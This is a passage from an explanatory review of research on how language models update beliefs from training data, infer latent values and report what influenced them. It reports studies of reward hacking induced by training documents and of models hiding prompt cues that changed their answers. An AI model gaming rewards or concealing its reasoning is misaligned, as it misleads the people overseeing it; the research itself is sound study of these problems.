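Edits can also affect claims that they shouldn't. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) followed chains of connected facts from an updated one. Models got some facts wrong that they had previously got right, even five links away. Over long distances, these errors were more persistent in larger models, while the smallest instruction-tuned model was least affected. In the Wikidata world, however, the probabilities of facts about other people hardly changed. An experimenter who teaches a large model that a kingdom has disbanded its army should therefore also ask about unrelated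 kingdoms, because if the probability of war falls for all of them, the model hasn't drawn the right inference about this one.

The reasons for a belief are also related claims, and they may not change when the belief does. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models usually gave supporting evidence before their opinions were edited. Afterwards, they gave no evidence for the new opinion or gave evidence against it, and they tended to return to the old opinion when challenged.

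*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely when revising their probabilities based on evidence in the prompt. It is unknown whether the same improvement extends to evidence that appears only in the training data. A larger version of the Wikidata experiment would show whether it does.

### Statements that shift a probability

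The edits in the Wikidata world were meant to replace one fact with another. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested for a more modest effect, in which a general statement in the training data makes related answers more or less likely. They used statements that conflicted with the pattern in the training examples. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 2 models on short profiles of teachers from different countries. In one version, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. The training data contained no profiles of teachers from certain countries, such as Italy, but included many sentences saying that almost all teachers from those countries were women.

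A model that followed the examples would make an Italian teacher a woman about 20% of the time. One that followed the statements would do so about 90% of the time. The researchers trained models with and without the statements and measured the difference in log odds:

effect = log odds after training with the statements − log odds after training without them

The effect counts as positive when it goes in the direction the statements implied. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and an effect of 0.69 nats doubles the odds. The fleet in the earlier example multiplied the odds of war by four, so it should have an effect of 1.39 nats. Raising a probability from 20% to 90% takes about 3.6 nats.

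The measured effects were much smaller. The effect was 0.52 nats in the largest GPT-3 model, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%. It was 1.46 nats in Llama 2 7B, enough to raise 20% to 52%, but only 0.99 nats in the larger Llama 2 13B, enough to raise 20% to 40%.

Even these shifts could come from word association, if "Italy" often appears near "female" in the training texts. The researchers had partly guarded against this by balancing statements about women with statements about the scarcity of men, so that "female" and "male" appeared about equally often. In three variations, they also asked the trained models about teachers from a country's capital instead of the country, trained new models on statements that mentioned only the country's large cities, and replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words like "men" and "women". The table gives the effects in nats.

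| Test | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 175B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and questions name the country | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Questions name the capital | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Statements name only large cities | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Statements avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

All the effects were positive and most were statistically significant, so word association can't be the whole explanation. Most were weaker than in the original test, some by more than half, as we would expect if word association explained part of the original shift. But a good reasoner would also give less weight to a statement about Milan when asked about all of Italy, so weaker effects are not necessarily a fault. Model size helped surprisingly little, given that the largest GPT-3 model had more than 400 times as many weights as the smallest.

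Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused to give advice about body parts but gave it about household objects. Adding statements that assistants should answer questions about certain other body parts raised the log odds of an answer by 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval ± 0.36). The paper describes this as a rise from 1% to 3%, but an increase of 0.58 nats would raise 1% only to about 1.8%. In the other experiment, they trained GPT-3 on weather reports that became rainier or sunnier through the year, plus statements about November and December. The effect was 0.34 nats, enough to raise a probability from 20% to 26%. But when the weather alternated between even and odd years, the statements had no measurable effect, which the researchers could not explain.

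They gave two reasons to doubt that the models were close to ideal Bayesian reasoners, although they weren't sure how to define the ideal. One was that GPT-3 and Llama 2 responded so differently to the same texts despite having fairly similar general abilities. This is not decisive, since two models that learned different things in their original training might reasonably trust the texts to different degrees.

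The other reason was that the models may have lacked evidence that the statements were accurate. To provide some, the researchers trained some models on additional statements about countries that did appear in the examples. If most of the French teachers in the examples are men and a statement says so too, the model has evidence that such statements can be trusted, and should rely more on the one about Italy. Adding these statements raised the effect only from 0.52 to 0.64 nats in the largest GPT-3 model, but from 0.31 to 0.61 in the smallest. In the medical experiment, the estimated effect was lower with the additional statements than without them.

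These models are now very old, but more recent work at Anthropic found shifts of about the same size using far more text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of a request. One set described Claude as doing this often and the other as never doing it. Neither set contained an example of the behaviour, and both used related words about equally often, so word association is again a less likely explanation.

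In the largest model of an internal series, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a Haiku model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The two increases are 0.71 and 0.60 nats in log-odds, close to the 0.58 in the medical experiment, even though the training sets contained roughly 90 to 150 million tokens. Someone who accepted that Claude often cheats would expect a rate well above 9%. One mid-sized model showed no increase, and the kind of further training that developers normally apply made the effects much weaker. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

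### Learning which sources to trust

How far a statement should shift a probability depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose two chronicles each report that a kingdom has built a fleet. If the first is right about such yes-or-no matters 95% of the time, its report should multiply the odds that the fleet was built by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A report from the second, if it is right only half the time, should multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

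Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns this distinction in training. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. They also trained it on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, while those with another never did.

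The second round of training included new definitions, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, but no questions about them. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the reliable tag had introduced them. Both tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from how reliable each tag had been in the first round. The difference was small for questions about a person's life and larger for questions that asked only who an alias stood for.

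The gap also depended on how reliable the tags had been. There was no gap when each tag had been right half the time, and it widened as one tag became more reliable and the other less. The gap first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size. These results are all in the direction Bayes' theorem requires. But the researchers counted correct answers and didn't measure probabilities, so nobody knows whether the models give a source that is right 95% of the time roughly the weight it deserves.

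The researchers also introduced some aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen. Contrary to the other results, the model was better at identifying who the aliases stood for with this tag than with the reliable one. An ideal reasoner would never do this, and the researchers couldn't explain it. When they trained the model on everything in a single round, it did better with the reliable tag.

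Slocum and colleagues found that the institutions quoted in their synthetic documents made no difference, which seems to conflict with the Pythia result. But their documents only named the sources, while Pythia's training data also included questions and answers that showed how reliable each tag was.

The reliability of a source may affect how much a model learns from a sentence, not how it uses the sentence later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, for definitions with the reliable tag, the weight changes that would teach the model a definition were more similar in direction to those that would teach it the matching answers, so learning one also helped with the other. They then trained probes on the model's internal activity while it answered questions. With the usual word order, they couldn't use the probes to identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably wasn't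 looking up the source at that point. If so, it differs from an ideal reasoner when a source loses its credibility. Someone who remembers which chronicle reported the fleet can discount the report after learning that the chronicler lied, but a model that has kept the claim without its source can't identify which claims to revise.

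## Can a model infer a probability from many scattered observations?

The training documents about the world of fleets and pacts could state that 20% of kingdoms go to war. Historical records rarely give such a rate. They describe one kingdom at a time, so a reader has to count to find it. A quantity that many texts together imply but none states is called a latent value.

Evans suggests that a model may infer a latent value, such as a coin's bias, partly during training, as it finds a more compact way to store the data. One number can replace hundreds of remembered flips. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) contains the main experiments on latent values. Its five tasks included writing down unknown functions and learning the bias of coins.

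### Hidden values and new questions

Each task starts from a latent value, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. One procedure uses this value to generate training documents, and another uses it to generate test questions that look quite different from the documents. For example, the documents might contain only the results of single flips, and a question might ask which coin to bet on.

| Task | What each training document gives | Latent value | Example of a test question |
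|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | The coin's chance of heads | Which of these coins should I flip to get heads? |
| Locations | The distance or direction between "City 50337" and a known city | City 50337 is Paris | What do people often eat in City 50337? |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function | The function, such as x + 14 | What does this function compute? |
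| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | The two functions in use | Which of these five functions could I have used? |
| Parity | Whether a sum of named variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The value of each variable | What is the value of this variable? |

The test prompts included none of the training documents, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers never trained a model on the kinds of question they used to test it, with one exception in the functions task.

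A model could still give the right answer by accident. It might often say x + 14 when asked to define an unknown function, regardless of what it had learned. Comparing it with the untrained model is a weak check, because the untrained model often refuses to answer. For most questions, the researchers therefore set a baseline by shuffling the prompts while keeping the target answer fixed. For example, they measured how often the model answered x + 14 when asked about one of the other functions. There were 19 functions, so a model that always gave one of the 19 definitions but ignored the function's name would be right 1 time in 19 on average. A score above the baseline means that the model has connected the definition with the right name. If a model gives many irrelevant answers, the baseline falls and becomes easier to beat.

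### A coin's bias from single flips

Each model in the coins task learned about four coins with meaningless names, such as KLS. Two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the other half. Each training document was a few lines of Python code that flipped one coin once, followed by the result. The code came in 15 versions, one of which printed "success" if the flip matched a bet. Each coin had 1,500 documents, and the models trained on the full set four times. They could learn a coin's bias only from how often each result followed the same code.

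A single flip gives very little evidence about whether a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 or 0.8. If both are equally likely at first, a head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%. A tail multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

A normal approximation shows how many flips it takes to tell the two coins apart 90% of the time. After n flips, their average numbers of heads differ by 0.1 × n. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458√n for one coin and √(n × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4√n for the other. The dividing line between them should lie about 1.28 standard deviations from each average, since 10% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point on one side. This gives

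0.1 × n = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) × √n

so √n is about 11 and n is about 121. The exact calculation in the paper gives 122 flips, or 200 for 95% confidence. With 122 flips, the coins land heads about 85 and 98 times on average, and the best rule is to answer 0.8 if there are at least 92 heads. A model that tells the coins apart this reliably must have combined information from at least that many documents.

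The researchers trained 24 GPT-3.5 models and 8 GPT-4 models. They tested each of them in six ways:

- say whether a coin is more likely to land heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips;
- write the code that defines the coin, including its chance of heads;
- say whether the coin is more or less likely to land heads;
- bet either 25 or 75 on heads, winning or losing that amount;
- choose the best of the four coins for getting heads or tails;
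- say whether the coin is fair or biased.

GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on the questions that required only the direction of the bias, such as the bet. But it couldn't distinguish biased coins from fair ones. Its answers were therefore inconsistent, since a coin that is more likely to land heads is biased. GPT-4 did very well on both kinds of question.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored low when asked for the size of the bias. All the trained models preferred 80 heads in 100 to 70, including those trained on coins with a 70% bias. But the preference was stronger in the models trained on 80%, so the researchers could use the probabilities the models gave to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by bias.

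A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model trained on a 70% bias gives the answer "80" a probability of 0.8, and a model trained on an 80% bias gives it 0.9. The first gives its correct answer, "70", a probability of only 0.2, so the two models average 0.55 on the correct answer, barely better than guessing. Yet anyone who compares their probabilities can tell which model is which. The models kept information about the size of the bias, but extracting it required comparing several models, because a user with only one would usually get the answer "80" either way.

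### Why the learned probabilities were too extreme

The researchers also used the probabilities each model gave to the two results in the training task to measure the bias it had learned. Training should push these probabilities towards the true rates, because a model predicts the flips best when the two match. Instead, the models learned much stronger biases than the true ones. The table gives approximate averages and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true rate (lower is better) for the learned value and for a constant forecast of 0.5.

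| True chance of the favoured side | Learned chance | Divergence of learned value | Divergence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair coin) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

For the coin with the 80% bias, the learned probability is worse by this measure than a forecast that ignores the data. Too few flips can't be the reason, because the share of heads in 1,500 independent flips would typically be within about one percentage point of the true rate.

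The researchers suggested two possible explanations for the exaggerated biases. Training chat models on human feedback tends to concentrate their probability on a few answers, and this might have exaggerated the biases. Alternatively, OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings are not public, might do something that usually helps but causes this error with random data. Repeating the task on an open model would test the second explanation.

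The exaggeration may explain the preference for 80 heads, since a model that has learned 0.82 should choose 80 over 70. To check whether the models' answers matched the wrong values they had learned, the researchers rescored the answers, treating the learned biases as correct. The result was inconclusive. Scores on choosing between two biases didn't change, while scores on writing the code rose for GPT-4 and fell for GPT-3.5.

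An error of this size would make a forecast of war badly wrong even if the model handled all the other evidence correctly. Suppose a model reads separate histories in which 20% of kingdoms go to war, but learns a base rate of 3%, as these models did for the rarer side of the 80% coins. It then correctly multiplies the odds of war by 4 for a fleet and by 0.5 for a pact. Its forecast is 6%, but the correct forecast is 33%. An experimenter who teaches rates through individual cases should therefore first check what rate the model has learned.

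### Cities, functions and parities

The other four tasks test whether a model can find a latent value, but none requires it to state a probability. In the locations task, GPT-3.5 learned distances and directions between five coded cities and hundreds of known ones, all at least 2,000 km away. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised. When asked for the city's name, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the four other options came from nearby countries. The researchers gave the model some help by stating in its instructions that each code stood for a real city.

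All five cities were deliberately chosen to be famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, so hundreds of distances should easily have distinguished them. In Bayesian terms, the model's prior for Istanbul was too strong for the evidence to overcome. A model that learns about an invented kingdom from scattered reports might similarly give answers that fit kingdoms in general, even when the reports contradict them.

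In the functions task, GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but had trouble with functions such as 3x + 2, which both multiply and add. Among the simple functions, it correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The model could also name an input that would produce a given output, although its training data always gave the input first. The reversal curse may not apply here because the model could already invert simple functions.

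Combining learned functions was harder. The researchers trained the model on examples of adding, subtracting and chaining eight of the functions, then tested it on combinations of the other functions. Only in this case did they train the model on the same kind of question they used to test it. The model beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting functions, but by only 6 when applying one function to the output of another.

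A model can use a latent value fairly accurately and still misstate it. In response to a reader's question on Treutlein and colleagues' online post about the paper, a coauthor compared how accurately the models defined a function with how accurately they predicted its outputs for inputs outside the training range. The correlation across models and functions was only about 0.16. One model had learned the function 1.75x and predicted 82% of these outputs correctly, but when asked for the definition it gave answers such as 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x. An experimenter who asks a model for the rate of war may likewise get a number that differs from the rate behind its forecasts.

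The mixture task removed the names that, in the coin and function tasks, gave models something to associate with what they learned and hinted that there was something to find. Each training document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, chosen at random, without any mention that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, and their first prediction gave the two functions equal probability. This doesn't contradict the coins result, because the models also learned the correct probability for fair coins. When the researchers asked which two of five functions were in use, the models did poorly, though better than the baseline.

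In the parity task, eight variables each had the value 0 or 1, and each document gave only whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most documents don't reveal the value of any single variable, so learning from those requires combining several. But variables could repeat within a sum, and if the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of documents were each enough to determine one variable. In A + A + B + B + C, for example, the pairs cancel and only C matters. The result is still impressive, since the model has to account for the cancellation, but it doesn't prove that the model solved many equations together.

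According to the authors' post, nearly every task they tried worked, although they had to adjust the difficulty, so the five tasks are probably not a few lucky successes from a much longer list.

### The same observations in a prompt

*Connecting the Dots* found that GPT-3.5, with 10, 100 or 200 of the training documents in its prompt, answered the same questions worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. On coins, locations and parity, it did no better than the baseline. Adding more documents made little or no difference. In contrast, when the training texts state facts outright, models usually reason better with those facts in the prompt.

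A shortage of evidence probably doesn't explain the coin results, because 200 flips of one coin would let an ideal reasoner distinguish a probability of 0.7 from 0.8 about 95% of the time. But the comparison favored fine-tuning, which used up to 32,000 relevant documents for a single question, on tasks the researchers had designed to suit it. They didn't try to improve the prompts or let the model reason in writing, which would have allowed it to count the heads. When prompted, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in early tests, and GPT-4o did better at locations, though still worse than a fine-tuned model.

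Because GPT-3.5 couldn't infer a coin's bias from 200 flips in its prompt, the researchers also concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the bias during training, rather than silently recalling and counting the flips when asked. This is plausible for the models they tested, but a newer model that can do more in a single forward pass might work differently.

The control for the kingdoms experiment assumes that a model can use facts in its prompt at least as well as facts in its weights. This result suggests that may not be true when the facts are thousands of separate observations. An experimenter who teaches the rate of war through individual histories should run two controls, one with the histories in the prompt and one with the rate itself in the prompt.

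### Larger and newer models

GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them, even though the training settings were chosen for GPT-3.5. On three of these tasks (coins, mixtures and parity), GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so it seems to have made better use of what it learned. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the opposite ranking for those three tasks, but GPT-4 did better in the detailed coin results. Larger models didn't always do better, though. Llama 3 also learned the parity task, and its version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the variables' values than the one with 70 billion.

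Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the locations and functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a newer open model. They fine-tuned it by adding small changes to its weights. When they changed every layer, the model learned the training task but almost completely failed the new questions. Changing only one layer worked much better. For the function 3x + 2, accuracy was high with any of a range of early and middle layers, and for locations the model had some success with certain middle layers.

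The researchers suggest that training a single layer makes it harder for the model to overfit, or fit the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to other questions. They also argue that fine-tuning mostly steers the model towards a concept it already has. Whatever the mechanism, a failure after one kind of fine-tuning doesn't show that a model is incapable of the inference. Wang, Engels and colleagues didn't include the coins task, so their results don't show whether a newer model would learn a probability more accurately.

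### From behaviour back to its cause

A model that has learned how warlike kingdoms behave might also have to infer what kind of kingdom one is from its behaviour. Imran and colleagues tested this kind of inference, called abduction, with their invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They wrote five questions and answers about each chatbot by hand and expanded these to 300. They then checked that none contained a sample of the behaviour, so that a model couldn't match one sample with another.

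To count as abduction, a model's answers had to meet two conditions. For the correct chatbot c, any other chatbot d and some observed replies,

P(c given the replies) > P(d given the replies)

P(c given the replies) > P(c without any replies)

The second condition matters because GPT-4o favoured the name Pangolin before it had seen any replies. A model with such a strong preference could meet the first condition for Pangolin without using the evidence.

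In the first experiment, GPT-4o saw the replies in its prompt and had learned the descriptions in training. It met both conditions only for Pangolin. Control models that had never trained on the descriptions saw the same replies and didn't identify themselves as any of the chatbots, so German replies alone don't lead a model to call itself Pangolin. The names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write, which the researchers considered as a possible reason those chatbots were harder. But name length wouldn't explain why GPT-4o was also worse at describing their behaviour.

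These conditions test only whether the probability moved in the right direction. For Pangolin, the rise from 49% to 84% multiplies the odds by about 5.5. An ordinary assistant very rarely answers an English question in German, so the evidence probably justified a much larger factor, but nobody can say how large. Chatbots with known rates of replying in German would allow a stricter test. Suppose one invented chatbot replies in German 80% of the time and another 20%, each reply is independent, and both chatbots are equally likely at the start. After three German replies and one English one, the odds in favour of the first chatbot are 4 × 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 16, so the model should give that chatbot a probability of 94%.

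In the second experiment, Imran and colleagues used training to teach the model the behaviour as well as the descriptions. They took a model that had learned the descriptions and trained it for seven more rounds on answers that never mentioned Axolotl. The share of words in these answers that began with vowels rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A control model that had not learned the descriptions went through the same rounds.

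Knowing about Axolotl made its behaviour easier for GPT-4o to learn. After four rounds, about half of the words in GPT-4o's answers began with vowels, while the control model took seven rounds to reach that level. GPT-4o mini showed no difference. A model trained on descriptions of unrelated chatbots would have been a better control, because the extra training could itself have changed how GPT-4o responded to the later rounds. For example, the descriptions were all of similar length and made the model's answers shorter.

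The researchers also asked the models for their names after each round, with no descriptions or sample replies in the prompt. An ideal reasoner would have become more confident that it was Axolotl as the answers came to resemble Axolotl's more closely. GPT-4o was most likely to give that name after round two, and by round six it was less likely to do so than before the first round. It named Axolotl more often than at the start only in rounds one to five, and more often than the other chatbots only from round three onwards, so the two results overlapped only in rounds three to five.

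Imran and colleagues suggest that the later rounds may have made the model forget the descriptions, a common side effect of further training. Asking the model after each round what kind of answers Axolotl gives would help test this. If it could still describe Axolotl but no longer said its own name was Axolotl, forgetting the description couldn't be the reason.

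## Can a model name the learned facts that its answer rested on?

A model could give the right probability of war for a kingdom with a fleet and a pact and still be unable to name the facts it used. Researchers know most about an easier case, where a cue in the prompt influences the answer. They can remove the cue and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes, which requires no further fine-tuning.

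### Cues in the prompt

In the latest version of their paper, Chua and Evans tested seven kinds of cue on three reasoning models and seven ordinary ones. When a cue switched a model's answer, a judge model checked whether the response acknowledged the cue. In one test, the prompt began with easy questions that had a black square beside each correct answer, and the real question had a square beside an answer that could be wrong. In another, the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. The table shows how often each reasoning model acknowledged a cue that had switched its answer, and the highest rate among the ordinary models.

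| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside an answer | 25% | 35% | 17% | 4% |
| A long argument for an answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| A wrong answer in a worked example | 25% | 49% | 14% | 2% |
| An inserted earlier answer | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

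The seventh cue, a white square, gave results similar to those for the black square. Answers can also switch by chance. Adding a neutral phrase to the prompt instead of a cue changed between 1% and 4% of answers. The inserted answer switched only about 2% of Gemini's answers, so Gemini's score of 0% in that row is weak evidence.

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought than ordinary models, and a long chain might mention a cue simply because it covers so much. To check for this, Chua and Evans also ran the judge on answers that the cue hadn't switched. Recall, the measure in the table, is the share of switched answers that came with an acknowledgement. Precision is the share of acknowledgements that came with a switched answer. For the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 59% and a precision of 63%. Gemini had a higher recall, 68%, but a precision of only 24%, so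 about three in four of its acknowledgements came with answers that the cue hadn't switched. Some of these acknowledgements may still have been accurate, because the professor's opinion can strengthen a choice that the model would have made anyway.

The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If DeepSeek-R1 had acknowledged the professor cue in a random 59% of its answers, its recall would still be 59%, but its precision would be only 14%, the share of all its answers that the cue switched. Its F1 score would then be 0.23 instead of the actual 0.61. Gemini scored 0.36, compared with 0.11 for random acknowledgement. Reasoning models beat random acknowledgement for every cue except the two in the bottom rows of the table, so their acknowledgements depend on whether the cue had an effect.

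Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learned not to mention cues. Developers often train such models with a second model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning, according to what people are likely to prefer. DeepSeek-R1's main training instead rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like. The researchers had no access to developers' scoring models, so they used GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that reached the same answer. It usually rated the response that didn't mention the cue higher. A rule that favoured the shorter response would have chosen the one that didn't mention the cue in 69% to 82% of pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are indirect evidence, since it may score responses differently from the models that developers use.

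### Disclosure in newer reasoning models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. A judge model read each chain of thought and classified 69.7% of them as openly relying on the hint to reach the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

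How often models disclosed a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They disclosed 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, disclosed 96.4% of hints about what an automated grader expected but only 24.2% of hints that cited a professor. How often a model discloses one kind of influence is therefore a poor guide to how often it will disclose another, such as the names of cities.

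The measured disclosure rate also depended on the method of judging. Young also tried a two-stage method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of models. Overall disclosure was 82.6% under this method. For the professor hint, it was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the single judge. Nearly every chain that the hint had influenced mentioned the professor, but the single judge found that only about half used the professor's opinion as a reason. Scoring the kingdoms experiment would raise the same problem, because a chain of thought can list a kingdom's cities without treating their names as a reason to expect war.

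Young also compared the results with an earlier study by Yanda Chen and others. By Young's account, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in that study, compared with 74.8% in the new one. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge defined disclosure more broadly, and that the model itself may have changed. Differences of this size make it hard to say how often reasoning models disclose hints in general. It's safer to compare models that took the same test, where reasoning models clearly disclosed hints more often than ordinary ones.

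### Describing trained behaviour

A model can't find the influence of its training by rereading the prompt, but it may still be able to describe the resulting behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles over safe rewards, without describing the behaviour in words. The models trained on risky choices could then describe themselves as risk-seeking.

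In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to take gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it tries to make the other person say a secret word without using the word itself. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was, and which word it was trying to make the user say. After ordinary fine-tuning, 100% of the answers about risk and 82% of those about code matched the trained behaviour. In the word game, the rate was 72% for the secret word "ring" and 68% for "spring".

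The researchers then looked for the smallest change with the same effect. They replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. They chose the numbers only to make the trained behaviour more likely, but the model's self-descriptions also changed. The rates were 100% for risk, 87% for code, and 66% and 61% for the two secret words.

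This result suggests a simple explanation for at least some self-descriptions. A push towards risk makes the model more likely both to choose a gamble and to write "risk" when asked what it prefers, so its description can match its choices without the model observing them. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced matching self-descriptions in only 10% to 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore doubt that the models have a single, general form of self-awareness.

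These models also only had to describe their own tendencies. In the kingdoms experiment, a comparable answer would be that the kingdom seems dangerous. To name the facts behind it, the model would still have to trace this impression back to Necross and Deathville. None of the three tests required a model to identify which part of its training had produced a tendency.

### Reporting learned weights

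Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something more precise. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condominiums, which differed in five attributes such as floor space and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total:

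total = sum over the five attributes of weight × value

If Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and floor space a weight of −40, he will choose a small, bright flat over a large, dark one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were fine-tuned on 50 choices by each character, but the training data never contained the weights.

Fine-tuned models rarely learn exactly what the data imply, as the exaggerated coin biases showed. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it actually used. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate chats, where the models couldn't see their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how closely each model's reports matched the weights the fine-tuned model used.

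| Model that gave the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on choices, then on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The random weights are the strongest part of the design because they kept models from guessing Macbeth's preferences from what people usually like. He was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the first row confirms that the original models couldn't guess his preferences. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. The best comparable result in people is about 0.80.

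Training on reports also helped with new characters whose choices the models had never learned. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could have used the same general beliefs about a character both to make the choices and to report the weights. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to use the scale.

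Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find their weights by introspection. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's preferences, much as one steering vector changed both a model's gambles and its description of itself. The researchers also point out that they tested whether models can report what influences them when asked, while tests with cues in the prompt mostly measure whether models do so without being asked. A model that passes their test could therefore still fail one that uses cues.

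### Citing the training document

Other researchers have tried to make models cite the document that supports an answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, though they also trained on reshuffled copies of that document. They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite sources. When it correctly answered questions about the other half, it ranked the right document first 47% of the time.

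This worked only when the identifier followed every sentence. If it came only at the end, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole document and usually couldn't produce it from a single fact. One remedy was to have the model answer the question, recite the rest of the document and then give the identifier. Writing out an intermediate step helped here, as it did with birth years and two-step questions.

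Longer and more varied documents are harder to cite. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a mixture of real texts and invented documents, with the title at the end of each passage. When the model answered questions about the invented documents, only 2.4% of its citations were correct. They then added about seven times as much training text, written by other models. Some of it consisted of questions about the contents of a named document, and some contained facts from several documents with citations to their titles. This raised the figure to 24.4%. The model answered only about 32% of the questions about the invented documents correctly, so it often didn't know the fact it was supposed to cite.

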